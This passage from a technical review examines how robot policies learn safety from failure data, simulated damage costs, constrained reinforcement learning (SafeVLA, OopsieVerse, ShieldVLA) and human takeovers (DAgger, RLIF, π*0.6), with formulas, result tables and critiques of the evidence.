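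This is evidence that a failure label should show when things went wrong, because a single mark at the end of the run, like DROID's, would not have been enough to produce the gain on hard tasks. But the gain was measured on 30 pouring tasks and 47 tool-use tasks. If each pouring task supplied one pair of runs, a gain of ten percentage points would be three pairs. The examples also came from the same tasks as the runs under test, so the experiment doesn't show that a recording of spilled nuts would help a model judge spilled tea. And the team measured agreement with evaluators, not whether a robot trained on the improved scores behaved more safely.

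### Is more failure data the answer?

Tian and colleagues consider four reasons why the shortage of robot failure data might not be a problem. One is that general models have already seen accidents on the web, so they might not need recordings of robots. They reply that web data are a poor substitute for examples that show a robot's own mistakes along with a human judgement of how bad they are. Their results partly support this, since GPT-5 presumably had plenty of accidents in its training data and still did poorly at ranking tool use. However, GVL shows GPT-5 the frames in random order and asks it to judge each one independently, which makes a brief collision hard to recognize. A newer model that watched the video in order might do better even without more failures in its training data.

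Reward models may lack information they need because cameras don't record force, touch, sound or temperature. Tian and colleagues answer that people can judge the same runs without force or touch readings. That is convincing for visible dangers, such as nuts on a table, but less so for hidden ones, because the experiment uses the evaluators' scores as the correct answers and couldn't reveal a danger that they also missed. For example, neither a person nor a model can tell from ordinary video whether tea is at 50 or 90 degrees. DROID's list of recorded data includes camera images, positions and speeds, but no forces or temperatures, so more failures recorded in the same way wouldn't solve this problem.

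A third proposal is to have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty, and to rely less on its score when that uncertainty is high. Developers still need bad runs to measure how often the model approves them, though the number needed isn't huge. By the formula used earlier for failure-free miles, if the model rejects all of 59 representative bad runs, a developer can be 95% confident that it approves fewer than one in 20. Uncertainty estimates can be useful even before a developer has those runs. A robot could slow down in any situation unlike its training data, although it would also slow down for the new lamp and would not slow down for a danger that resembles that data.

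Finally, engineers could write rules instead of training a reward model. A rule that the lid must not touch the bowl would have caught the mistake in the video if the robot could detect the contact. Tian and colleagues reply that rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world, but they expect rules and learned rewards to complement each other. They answer this objection to reward models least fully, and it has merit. A rule needs far less data when engineers can name the hazard and sensors can measure it. Failure data matter most for hazards that nobody has written a rule about, such as the tea-bag string, and for those that are easier to recognize than to define.

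### Learning from a crash without copying it

Behaviour cloning raises the probability of every action in its data, so adding a recorded collision would make the policy more likely to repeat the steering that caused it.

Reinforcement learning from stored data handles this better, but not automatically. The method that Wang and colleagues adapted for their navigation robot trains the policy to lower

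$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi} = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta A(s,a)}\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the recorded action, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is an estimate of how much better that action is than what the robot could usually expect in that situation. The constant $\beta$, which the team set to 1, controls how much the advantage affects the weight. An average action has an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1, while a bad action with an advantage of −2 has a weight of about 0.14. The weight is never negative, so the policy still copies the bad action, only less strongly. This helps explain why mixing collisions directly into the data did worst in the comparison of four methods described earlier.

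The team's best method avoids this by averaging only over successes in the formula, while still using crashes to lower the value estimates near obstacles. A successful run through a narrow gap where other runs crashed then gets less weight than one that went around. Collisions made up 10% of the stored data but only 1.5% of the samples in each update of the value estimates, a share the team kept low so that the robot would not become too cautious to move.

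The overall collision rate with this method is equivalent to 49 collisions in 450 test runs, compared with 59 for behaviour cloning. Eight of the ten avoided collisions were in the hardest of the three simulated rooms, where the rate fell from 30.7% to 25.3%, and the other two rooms had one fewer each. The team also tested the policies on a physical wheeled robot and a four-legged one. In the runs they show, only the policy with the new method reached its goals without hitting anything or getting stuck, and it avoided a pedestrian who stepped out suddenly. They report no collision rates for the physical robots.

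In this experiment every failure was a collision, so every failed run was also unsafe. If a developer used the same method on the tea deliveries, sorting them by whether the tea arrived, the policy would copy the 30 runs in which the robot delivered the tea but endangered somebody. The runs in which the robot stopped for the child and put the mug on a shelf would count as failures, and training would lower the value of stopping. The developer would have to sort the runs by danger instead, so someone would have to watch the successful runs too.

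## Experiments that teach caution in simulation

Published recordings contain few labelled dangers, so recent experiments let a policy make mistakes in simulation, measure the harm, and train the policy to cause less harm.

### A limit on harm and a price that adjusts

The standard method is constrained reinforcement learning, which applies the limit on average cost described earlier. Let $J_r(\theta)$ be the expected total reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, $J_c(\theta)$ its expected total cost, and $b$ the limit. Training looks for

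$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) \le b$$

Neural networks are hard to train under a strict limit, so the training program turns the limit into a price. The price is a number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, which is the number of reward points that the program deducts for each unit of cost. Each round of training then has three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and the program records the reward and the cost.
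2. The program updates the price to $\lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - b)$, or to zero if that is negative. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the price moves.
3. The program adjusts the policy to raise $J_r - \lambda J_c$.

While the policy exceeds the safety limit, the penalty for unsafe behavior rises every round. Once the policy is under the limit, the penalty falls and the task counts for more.

In the earlier tea example, the policy rushed when the penalty for a scald was 100 points. Under the limit of one scald in 5,000 trips, the penalty rises for as long as the policy always rushes, and above about 222 points the slow trip is worth more than the quick one. The designer chooses the limit and doesn't have to guess the penalty. The limit applies only to the average, so a policy that rushed on one trip in nine would still meet it.

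The robot usually incurs a cost only when harm occurs, which is too late to brake. Training programs therefore also train a cost critic, a network that estimates how much cost will follow from the current situation. After many collisions, its estimate starts to rise before contact, so the policy can learn to slow down earlier. Needing so many collisions is a strong reason to do this training in simulation.

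### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to SPOC, a VLA that had learned household tasks by imitation in simulation. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both ("fetch"). The team drew on 150,000 computer-generated interiors and tested the policies in houses that they had kept out of training. Five kinds of event each added 1 to the cost:

- The robot collides in a tight corner.
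- It hits something that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- It disturbs fragile items near the one it is handling.
- It knocks down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- It touches dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

A simulator makes some of these events much easier to detect. To find precariously placed objects, the program pushes every object slightly, records which ones move, and puts them all back.

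The main comparison was with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train the same starting model for task success alone. In another version of FLaRe, the team subtracted the safety costs from the reward with a fixed weight.

| Training method | Find: success, violations per run | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43%, 13.5 | 86%, 10.3 | 14%, 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82%, 12.4 | 91%, 7.1 | 61%, 43.4 |
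| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75%, 4.8 | 92%, 7.5 | 45%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 87%, 1.9 | 93%, 0.4 | 64%, 8.1 |

Across the three tasks combined, SafeVLA had 84% fewer violations than FLaRe and a slightly higher success rate. The fixed penalty reduced violations on two tasks but also reduced success on both.

Eight violations per fetch is still a lot for a household. The number is largely due to the limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 8.7 violations per fetch. They based the limit on a careless policy rather than on what a family would accept. When they tightened it to 10% on the finding task, violations fell further, with perhaps a small loss of success.

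The trained policy also failed more safely. When given unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success nearly impossible, FLaRe averaged 72 violations per run, many of them repeated collisions, while SafeVLA averaged 2.2. The SafeVLA robot tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop.

Another experiment tested whether the training scenes need to contain the hazards by applying the same constraint in simple one-room scenes without them. On the finding task, violations rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per run and success fell from 87% to 65%. The simpler rooms may account for part of the difference, but the result suggests that a robot learns little from a cost function if it seldom meets the events the function penalizes.

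Training on the finding task took 15 million steps, or at least 25,000 runs if each lasted up to 600 steps, as in the tests. At two violations per run, the robot would have committed about 50,000 violations while learning, too many for any developer to do this training in real homes.

The team's only test outside simulation was a pick-up task on a two-armed robot. Software first converted the camera images into object positions, and the team tuned the simulator to match the robot's movements. They report that the robot avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they don't say how many trials they ran or how often it failed. They call their reliance on simulation the work's main limitation.

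### Measuring damage in OopsieVerse

SafeVLA assigns a cost of 1 whether the robot nudges a glass or smashes it. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) measure how bad the damage is. They point out that most robot simulators don't compute damage, so a mug dropped on simulated tiles stays whole and the run can still count as a success.

In OopsieVerse, the robot and every object start with a health of 100. An object made of several parts has the health of its most damaged part. At each moment, the program subtracts any new mechanical, heat or liquid damage, and health never recovers.

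For mechanical damage, the program takes the contact forces on a part and splits each one by direction. Let $F_\parallel$ be the total force along the direction in which the part is accelerating, which is large in a collision or a drop. Let $F_\perp$ be the total force at right angles to it, which captures squeezing and pressing. The damage in one time step is

$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \, \max\left(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0\right)$$

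Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force (this $\alpha$ is different from the earlier one). $E$ is the load the object can bear without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage grows above that load.

Suppose a mug has $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $E = 25$ and $\Lambda = 2$, and the robot bumps it against a shelf with $F_\parallel = 30$ newtons and $F_\perp = 20$. The load is 30 + 10 = 40, which is 15 over the threshold, so the mug's health drops by 30 points to 70. If the robot kept pressing equally hard, its health would reach zero in the fourth time step. A load of 24 would do no damage in this model however often the robot repeated it, although real objects can wear out.

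Temperature damage grows with the number of degrees above or below the range an object tolerates. Liquid damage grows with the number of simulated liquid particles touching the object, once that number passes a threshold. A designer can give a laptop a low threshold for liquid and a saucepan a high one for heat. Only one of the two simulators the team used tracks heat and liquids.

The benchmark has 32 household tasks, most with a tempting shortcut that finishes the job but risks damage. The team first used the health scores to improve demonstrations. Some teleoperators saw live health bars while steering the simulated robot, and others saw only the video. The team then trained imitation policies on different selections of these recordings and counted a run as safe if it succeeded and every object's health stayed above 95. On the countertop-wiping task, a policy trained on all the recordings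 succeeded in every run, but only 35% of the runs were safe. Across the five tasks, policies were substantially safer when trained on recordings made with health bars, or on data with damaging runs or moments removed. The program detected damage that a person would otherwise have had to find by watching successful runs.

For reinforcement learning, Balaji and colleagues subtracted damage from the task reward at a fixed rate $w$:

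$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}})$$

This is a fixed penalty and not a constraint, so the designer has to choose $w$. Further training with the penalty raised safe success from 20% to 100% on moving a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% on shelving a cereal box among fragile objects. The cereal-box method left the existing policy unchanged and adjusted only the random input from which the policy generates movements, which may have limited what the method could learn. On a third task, placing a plate, policies trained from scratch had a safe success rate of over 80% with the penalty and almost zero without it.

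The team also tested NVIDIA's GR00T, a VLA, without training it further on these tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs and did so safely in 8%. It lit a wood fire in 60% of runs, but never safely. The paper reports 30 runs per task, but all the percentages fit 25, so the 4% is probably a single run.

These figures depend on the damage settings. Average health in the microwave-door task was 34 out of 100, so by the simulator's measure the damage went well beyond scratches. But people set each object's thresholds by hand, and the team did not compare the computed damage with real broken objects. If the door's threshold is too low, an ordinary firm pull counts as damage. Comparisons between two policies under the same settings are more reliable than the absolute rates.

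### The test on a physical arm

OopsieVerse also includes a quantitative hardware test of two imitation policies transferred from simulation to a Franka Panda robot arm. The arm had to shelve a cereal box near fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. One policy had learned from demonstrations recorded without health bars. The other had learned from demonstrations recorded with and without them, after the team removed every run in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy had 20 trials, ten per task.

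| Result on the physical arm | Without health information | Damaging runs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 70% (14 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) |
| Finished it safely | 5% (1 of 20) | 65% (13 of 20) |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% (15 of 20) | 15% (3 of 20) |

The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the test shows that the second policy was safer than the first. It doesn't show that the second policy was safe, because three unsafe runs in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

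The robot also had an easier problem than it would have in a home, because the policies received the positions of the objects as numbers and didn't have to find the laptop with a camera. Since a real bottle has no health score, the team judged safety by looking for visible damage, spills on sensitive objects and unsafe contact. The two policies learned from different sets of demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing damaging runs and how much from the live health bars. The test did not include the damage penalty, so the increase from 20% to 100% on the cup of water has been shown only in simulation.

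Even so, the experiment is fairly good evidence that a rough damage formula can teach caution that carries over to real bottles and real water. The formula only had to identify which demonstrations were careless, not predict exactly when a bottle would break.

### Fewer catastrophes without foresight

A robot that carries tea safely should slow down before a child reaches it. In September 2026, Tetteh and Fleming examined in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* whether image scores could provide early warning of danger during training. They used CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a written description, to score views from simulated vehicles against descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier."

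They added the scores to constrained reinforcement learning by giving the policy a small bonus for high scores on desirable descriptions and including the average score for dangerous descriptions in the update of the penalty weight $\lambda$. They compared this method with ordinary constrained training in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and counted a run as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the limit.

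The catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest setting, which had the densest traffic and the largest map. It barely changed in the medium setting, from 26.0% to 28.0%, and rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easy setting. The easy setting had only three training runs per method, compared with ten in the hard setting, but quoting only the hard-setting result could still mislead readers.

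The gain in the hard setting probably didn't come from the price. The program averages the danger scores over 20,000 steps before the update, which erases any information about what happened just before a crash. Removing the scores from the recorded updates changed the recalculated price by less than 0.0004 in every run.

To test for foresight directly, Tetteh and Fleming compared scores from the 1 to 40 steps before a contact on a simulated racetrack with scores from other moments. The danger score tended to be lower before contact, although it would need to be higher to serve as a warning. The score for desirable scenes was also lower, as expected of a warning, so the evidence against foresight is strongest for the danger descriptions. They didn't run this test in MetaDrive, where the gain appeared, and none of the racing policies they evaluated completed even one stage of the track.

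Part of the gain may have come from policies doing less. In the hard setting, 29% of runs with the image scores had no cost but also little reward, compared with 5% under ordinary training. On the racetrack, policies that travelled further almost always had higher costs. A robot can avoid violations by not attempting its task, so a drop in violations is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the task the robot still does. SafeVLA's results are more convincing in this respect because success rose while violations fell.

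### ShieldVLA and training for the worst moment

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, change what the critic estimates. An ordinary cost critic adds up expected future harm. ShieldVLA's critic estimates the worst moment still to come, assuming that the robot does its best to stay safe from now on:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

The margin $\ell$ is positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones, like the distance function described earlier. Suppose the mug is a metre from the child but the arm is moving too fast to stop in time. Then $\ell$ is still positive, but $V$ is negative because no action can prevent contact.

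Where the critic's safety estimate is well above zero, the program trains the policy only to finish the task. Elsewhere, it trains the policy only to raise that estimate. A Lagrange multiplier would instead apply the same safety weight everywhere. With ShieldVLA, a robot could learn to move quickly down an empty corridor and still be careful near the child.

The critic needs a margin for every camera image. To get these margins, Tayal and Nambi had Qwen3-VL-8B, a general image-and-text model, rate each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. They then fitted the ratings to one label per run, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened. This could be useful for real recordings, where labelling each image would take too long.

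The comparison between the method and SafeVLA used five simulated environments, with 200 test runs in each. A run counted as a "safe success" if the robot reached the goal without any violations.

| Environment | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA | Cost per run, SafeVLA | Cost per run, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.9 |
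| SafeVLA's houses, finding | 59% | 68% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| SafeVLA's houses, fetching | 34% | 49% | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| Robot arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.5 |

Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but their table gives 55% if we add up the costs of all five environments and 47% if we average the five reductions. ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA in every environment on both measures, though it still failed to finish safely in 32% to 68% of runs. Zhang and colleagues reported that SafeVLA had 87% success at finding objects, but by the stricter measure in this comparison, only 59% of its runs were both successful and free of violations.

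Two further experiments help explain the gain. In one, with the small wheeled robot, the team kept the critic but used it as an ordinary penalty in every situation. Cost was 7.8 per run, much closer to ShieldVLA's 6.9 than to SafeVLA's 14.6, but safe success fell from 54% to 33%. So separating the two kinds of training seems to have helped the robot finish its task more than it reduced harm.

The team also replaced the image ratings with a simple signal of whether the robot had collided. This lowered the cost further, to 2.8 for the wheeled robot and 1.2 for the arm, but safe success fell to 31% and 25%. In the fetching task, the simple signal raised both safe success, from 49% to 60%, and the cost. More detailed labels did not improve both measures in every task.

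The ratings themselves gave little advance warning. Using them to pick the dangerous image from a pair, one taken shortly before a contact and one safe, would work about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This fits Tetteh and Fleming's finding that general image models are poor at predicting collisions. If ShieldVLA's robots did learn to act early, the critic probably learned this from the sequence of events during practice.

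The robot has to get close to danger during practice for the critic to learn the boundary of safety. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the critic learns this boundary only in situations the robot visits, and that the designer has to tune the method by hand for very rare dangers. ShieldVLA has not been tested on a physical robot.

### Hazards without a cost, and missing people

No cost function includes every hazard, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether caution extends to hazards outside it. They had the language model GPT-4 study unsafe runs and suggest five new categories, including hitting walls, getting stuck in doorways and knocking objects over. SafeVLA averaged 0.5 of these violations per run, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. But the original five checks already caught 95% to 100% of the events in the new categories. The policy was avoiding the same collisions under new names, so the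 result is weak evidence about a hazard as different as the tea-bag string.

These experiments include almost no people. None of SafeVLA's five hazards involves a person, OopsieVerse tracks the health of objects and the robot, and the obstacles in ShieldVLA are furniture, cylinders and simple shapes. This could make a robot more dangerous in some situations. Suppose the mug is about to tip and the robot can turn it towards a laptop or a child. OopsieVerse's damage penalty would deduct points for spilling on the laptop but not on the child.

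A developer could add a person to the simulation as one more object with a health score. The existing formulas would work, but someone would have to choose the damage thresholds, and an error would matter more for skin than for a cereal box. The liquid formula would also need to change, because it counts particles regardless of temperature, so cold water and hot tea do the same liquid damage. Harm to people would also need more weight in the reward. If 30 points of damage to a child and 30 to a laptop reduce the reward equally, the robot will treat the two harms as interchangeable.

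The simulated child would also have to react to the robot like a real child, for example by stopping to look at it, reaching for the mug or changing direction when the arm moves. Simulators trained on recordings may produce more lifelike movement, but they need recordings of people near robots. The hardware tests can't fill this gap because they measured what happened to bottles and a laptop, which stay still as the robot approaches.

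## How human takeovers are turned into training signal

Simulated training leaves out most of what people do around a robot. Takeovers capture some of it because they happen while the robot is working around real people, such as a child in the room. A takeover provides only a few seconds of recording, and someone has to decide what the policy should learn from it.

Suppose a tea-carrying robot makes ten decisions a second while a supervisor watches. A takeover then has four parts:

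| Part | In the tea delivery | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| The seconds before | The robot crosses the living room at full speed as the child runs in | Which situations and actions lead to danger |
| The seizure | The supervisor grabs control when the mug is 40 centimetres from the child | That she found the robot's behaviour unacceptable |
| The correction | She pulls the mug up and back for two seconds | What to do from a bad position |
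| The handing back | The child has gone, and she releases the controls | That she is content for the robot to continue |

### Copying the correction

The earliest of these methods, DAgger, dates from 2011. The robot runs its own policy, a person gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the policy trains on the enlarged dataset. This addresses the weakness of behaviour cloning described earlier, that small errors carry the robot into situations no demonstration contains. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the theoretical result that total error can grow with the square of the task's length under plain behaviour cloning, but only in proportion to the length under DAgger. Doubling the length of the delivery could therefore quadruple the error under behaviour cloning but only double it under DAgger.

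People find it awkward to label a moving robot's situations one by one. HG-DAgger, from 2018, instead lets a supervisor take the controls and records her actions until she releases them. The policy is still trained by behaviour cloning, and the takeover affects it only by determining which moments enter the dataset.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes Sirius, a system from 2022, as treating takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how far the supervisor trusts the robot, then reweighting the data before the next round of training. As with the recorded collisions discussed earlier, giving a low weight to the robot's actions in the seconds before a takeover would make the policy copy them less but wouldn't teach it to avoid them.

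### Penalizing the takeover

Luo and colleagues observe that a mistake is often easier to notice than to correct well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies her learns to brake late and hard instead of avoiding the situation.

Their method, RLIF, uses the takeover itself as a penalty. The reward for the robot's action at step $t$ is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the supervisor takes over at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

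There is no reward for finishing the task. A critic estimates the total future penalty after taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}\right]$$

Each update moves this estimate towards $r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the current policy would choose next. The penalty therefore spreads backwards one step at a time. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and a takeover always follows, the estimate approaches −1 for the last action before the takeover, −0.99 for the one before it, and $-0.99^{30}$, or about −0.74, for an action three seconds earlier. The training program then adjusts the policy to prefer actions with higher estimates.

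### One takeover, two lessons

Under HG-DAgger, the takeover in the living room adds 20 examples to the dataset, one for each decision in the two-second correction. In all of them the mug is already close to the child, and the action is to pull it up and back. The policy therefore learns to snatch the mug away from a nearby child, which can spill the tea. None of the examples shows the robot slowing down as the child comes through the door, so the robot may well rush in again on the next trip.

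Under RLIF, the same takeover gives a reward of −1 to the last action of the approach, and the critic passes part of the penalty back to the moment the child appeared. Suppose continuing at full speed from that moment leads to a takeover three seconds later on half of all trips, and slowing down does so on one trip in 50. The critic's estimates are then about −0.37 for continuing at full speed and −0.015 for slowing down, so the policy learns to slow down.

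But a single takeover can't establish that speed was the problem, because the penalty also spreads to harmless actions, such as turning into the living room. To separate the effect of speed from theirs, the critic needs other trips, some fast and some slow, with and without takeovers, and a supervisor who reacts in time on every trip. Luo and colleagues leave the safety of this kind of exploration to future work.

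The simulation tests of RLIF used software supervisors of varying skill. Each had a separate measure of how well the robot was doing and usually took over when its own action would have been clearly better. A score of 100 matches the performance of a reference expert.

| Simulated task | Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | About 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
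| | About 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Two-legged walking | About 110 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| | About 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| One-legged hopping | About 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

With poor supervisors, RLIF did far better than copying the supervisor's actions. Timing the takeovers at random removed most of that advantage in the pen and walking tasks, so the timing did carry information. In hopping, random takeovers still gave a score of 75, though results varied widely between repeated trials. The gap between RLIF and copying was smaller with good supervisors. HG-DAgger, which learns by copying, scored 113 when the best walking supervisor took over at random for 85% of steps.

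Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a physical arm with a human supervisor. The arm fit a peg into a hole in every test run after 20 minutes of training, and unfolded a cloth in 95% of runs. A takeover to help a stalled robot gives the same −1 reward as one to protect a child, so the policy learns to avoid takeovers whether or not anyone was in danger.

### Storing corrections for reinforcement learning

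HIL-SERL, published in 2025, gives the robot a reward for the task and uses takeovers to help it reach that reward sooner. According to Lin and colleagues, the program stores each corrective step in both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, then trains on a mixture of the two. The critic uses these corrections to learn how likely success is after the supervisor's actions.

Rewarding task completion works well when the supervisor guides a peg into its hole. But if she interrupts a tea delivery and puts the tea on a shelf to protect a child, the run earns no reward, so nothing trains the critic to rate her action highly.

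Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, argue that a takeover expresses a preference for the supervisor's action over the one the robot proposed in that situation. In one example, a robot must press a bell from above. When trained without the preference, the robot hurried to make contact and often moved sideways near the bell, which risks tipping it over. With the preference, training also pulls the policy towards the supervisor's action and away from the rejected one.

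The strength of the pull depends on a learned "gate" between 0 and 1. In situations where a takeover happened, its target is

$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s)=\sigma\big(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,\tilde a_w)\big)$$

where $a_p$ is the supervisor's action, $\tilde a_w$ is what the current policy would do, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate lets the robot outgrow a clumsy correction. But $Q$ here estimates success at the task. If holding the mug back makes a delivery less likely, $Q$ will be lower for the supervisor's action, and the gate will fall below one half. The protective lesson would then count for less precisely because it interfered with the delivery.

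### Spreading one takeover over the future

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the supervisor sees a forecast of the robot's path over the next ten steps and can take over before anything goes wrong. Early takeovers are safer, but they leave no recordings of the dangerous situations they prevented. The training program fills the gap with predicted situations. It assumes that the supervisor would prefer her action to the robot's in each of the next few predicted situations as well as in the current one, and lowers the quantity

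$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $a^+$ is the supervisor's action, $a^-$ is the rejected one, and $\beta$ is a constant the team set to 0.1. The loss falls as the policy makes $a^+$ more probable relative to $a^-$. The policy is also trained to copy the supervisor's actions directly.

In the tea delivery, the program would predict where the mug would have been 0.1 to 0.4 seconds later, with each position closer to the child. It would store "pull back" as better than "keep going" at every position. This method extends the correction to the dangerous positions that the supervisor kept the mug from reaching, whereas RLIF applies the penalty for a takeover to the earlier actions that led to it.

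The forecast can't extend very far. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the trained policy can be than the supervisor:

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)=O\left(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

The left side is the gap in expected reward between the supervisor's policy and the robot's, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error. A longer forecast reduces $\delta_{\text{dist}}$, the mismatch between the situations in the data and those the robot meets, but raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$, the error in assuming that the same correction still applies. For example, pulling the mug straight back may be wrong once the child has run past. In simulated driving, a forecast of four steps (0.4 seconds) worked best.

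Five students with driving licences supervised the policy in that simulator. After 10,000 training steps, or about 12 minutes, the policy completed 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method and 95% for the students. The results of a separate test with a software supervisor suggest that rejected actions are worth recording. The success rate was 81% with the full method but 36% when the policy copied the supervisor's actions in the predicted situations and ignored the rejected actions.

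### Taking over before the mistake

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, brought early takeovers to a physical arm. The supervisor wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds in the room, and she takes over if the plan looks wrong. While she moves the arm, the policy still generates a plan from the arm's current position every half second, and the program pairs each rejected plan with what the arm did next. This is one of the few methods that also use the return of control. When the supervisor lets go, the program treats this as approval of the latest plan and doesn't store it as a bad example.

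The team compared early takeovers with ordinary ones, made without the headset preview. They also compared plain copying, as in HG-DAgger, with training on preferences. The table gives the share of 25 test runs that succeeded, after five episodes of corrections:

| Training method | Timing of takeovers | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Ordinary | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
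| Copying | Early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Copying | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| Preferences | Ordinary | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Preferences | Early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| Preferences | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

Early takeovers helped on most tasks when combined with preferences, but gave no consistent gain when the policy only copied them. They also made robots less likely to perform recovery motions when nothing had gone wrong, a habit that policies pick up from late corrections. Averaged over the four tasks and several amounts of demonstration data, success was 70% with preferences and early takeovers, compared with 44% with HG-DAgger and ordinary takeovers. For X-VLA, a VLA tested on three of the tasks, the averages were 77% and 58%.

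Preference training collapsed when the dataset mixed two early episodes with three ordinary ones, although it worked better with either kind alone. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value of mixing depends on the training method, but they don't identify the cause. The collapse is worrying because a supervisor in a home would sometimes foresee the danger and sometimes react late, so her takeovers would usually be mixed.

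### Corrections and practice at Physical Intelligence

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines takeovers with much larger amounts of other data. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) that first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then practises a particular task on physical robots, with an expert correcting some of the runs.

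After each round, people mark every run as a success or failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The program uses these predictions to label each stored action "positive" if it helped enough and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels. In use, it receives the label "positive" so that it produces the better actions.

Corrections always get the positive label, which assumes that the expert acts well. Amin and colleagues say corrections are useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot how to recover. They don't expect corrections alone to be enough, because taking over disrupts the run, experts are inconsistent, and a takeover can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. The robot has to improve those qualities through its own practice.

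On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Since the method combines practice with corrections, these figures don't show how much the corrections contributed.

The reward subtracts one point for every step and a large amount for a failed run, but nothing for a takeover. If the supervisor took over to save the child and the robot then delivered the tea, the run would count as a success. The robot's rush across the living room could get a positive label for saving time, although the data would also include the supervisor's correction.

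### Letting software take over

All these methods need a person to watch the robot. Lin and colleagues built a system that learns when to intervene, what help to give and when to return control. It chooses among the learning policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a programmed routine for the task. Its score is the task reward minus a penalty for using help.

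The program sets aside periods in which the policy must act alone, because constant help would make it impossible to tell whether the policy had improved. It lengthens these periods after the policy repeatedly performs well. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

Across five physical tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 89.7% of runs, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL. People controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. However, software and people together controlled 56% of steps, so the total amount of help hardly changed. Most of the reduction in human control came from software taking over the human's work.

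The 0.77% also excludes the time a person spent watching the robot, ready to override it. Lin and colleagues report that people mostly stepped in early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. Their software learns when help makes success more likely, not when a child is in danger. In a home, people would also be exposed to the policy whenever it ran without help.

### Counting harm instead of success

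Nearly all these experiments measure task success, speed or human effort. Amin and colleagues count spilled coffee and a dropped coffee holder as failures, but they also count runs that were merely too slow, so their success rate doesn't separate the two. Cai and colleagues plot a safety cost during training in simulation. Neither experiment shows how often a robot trained on takeovers endangers people.

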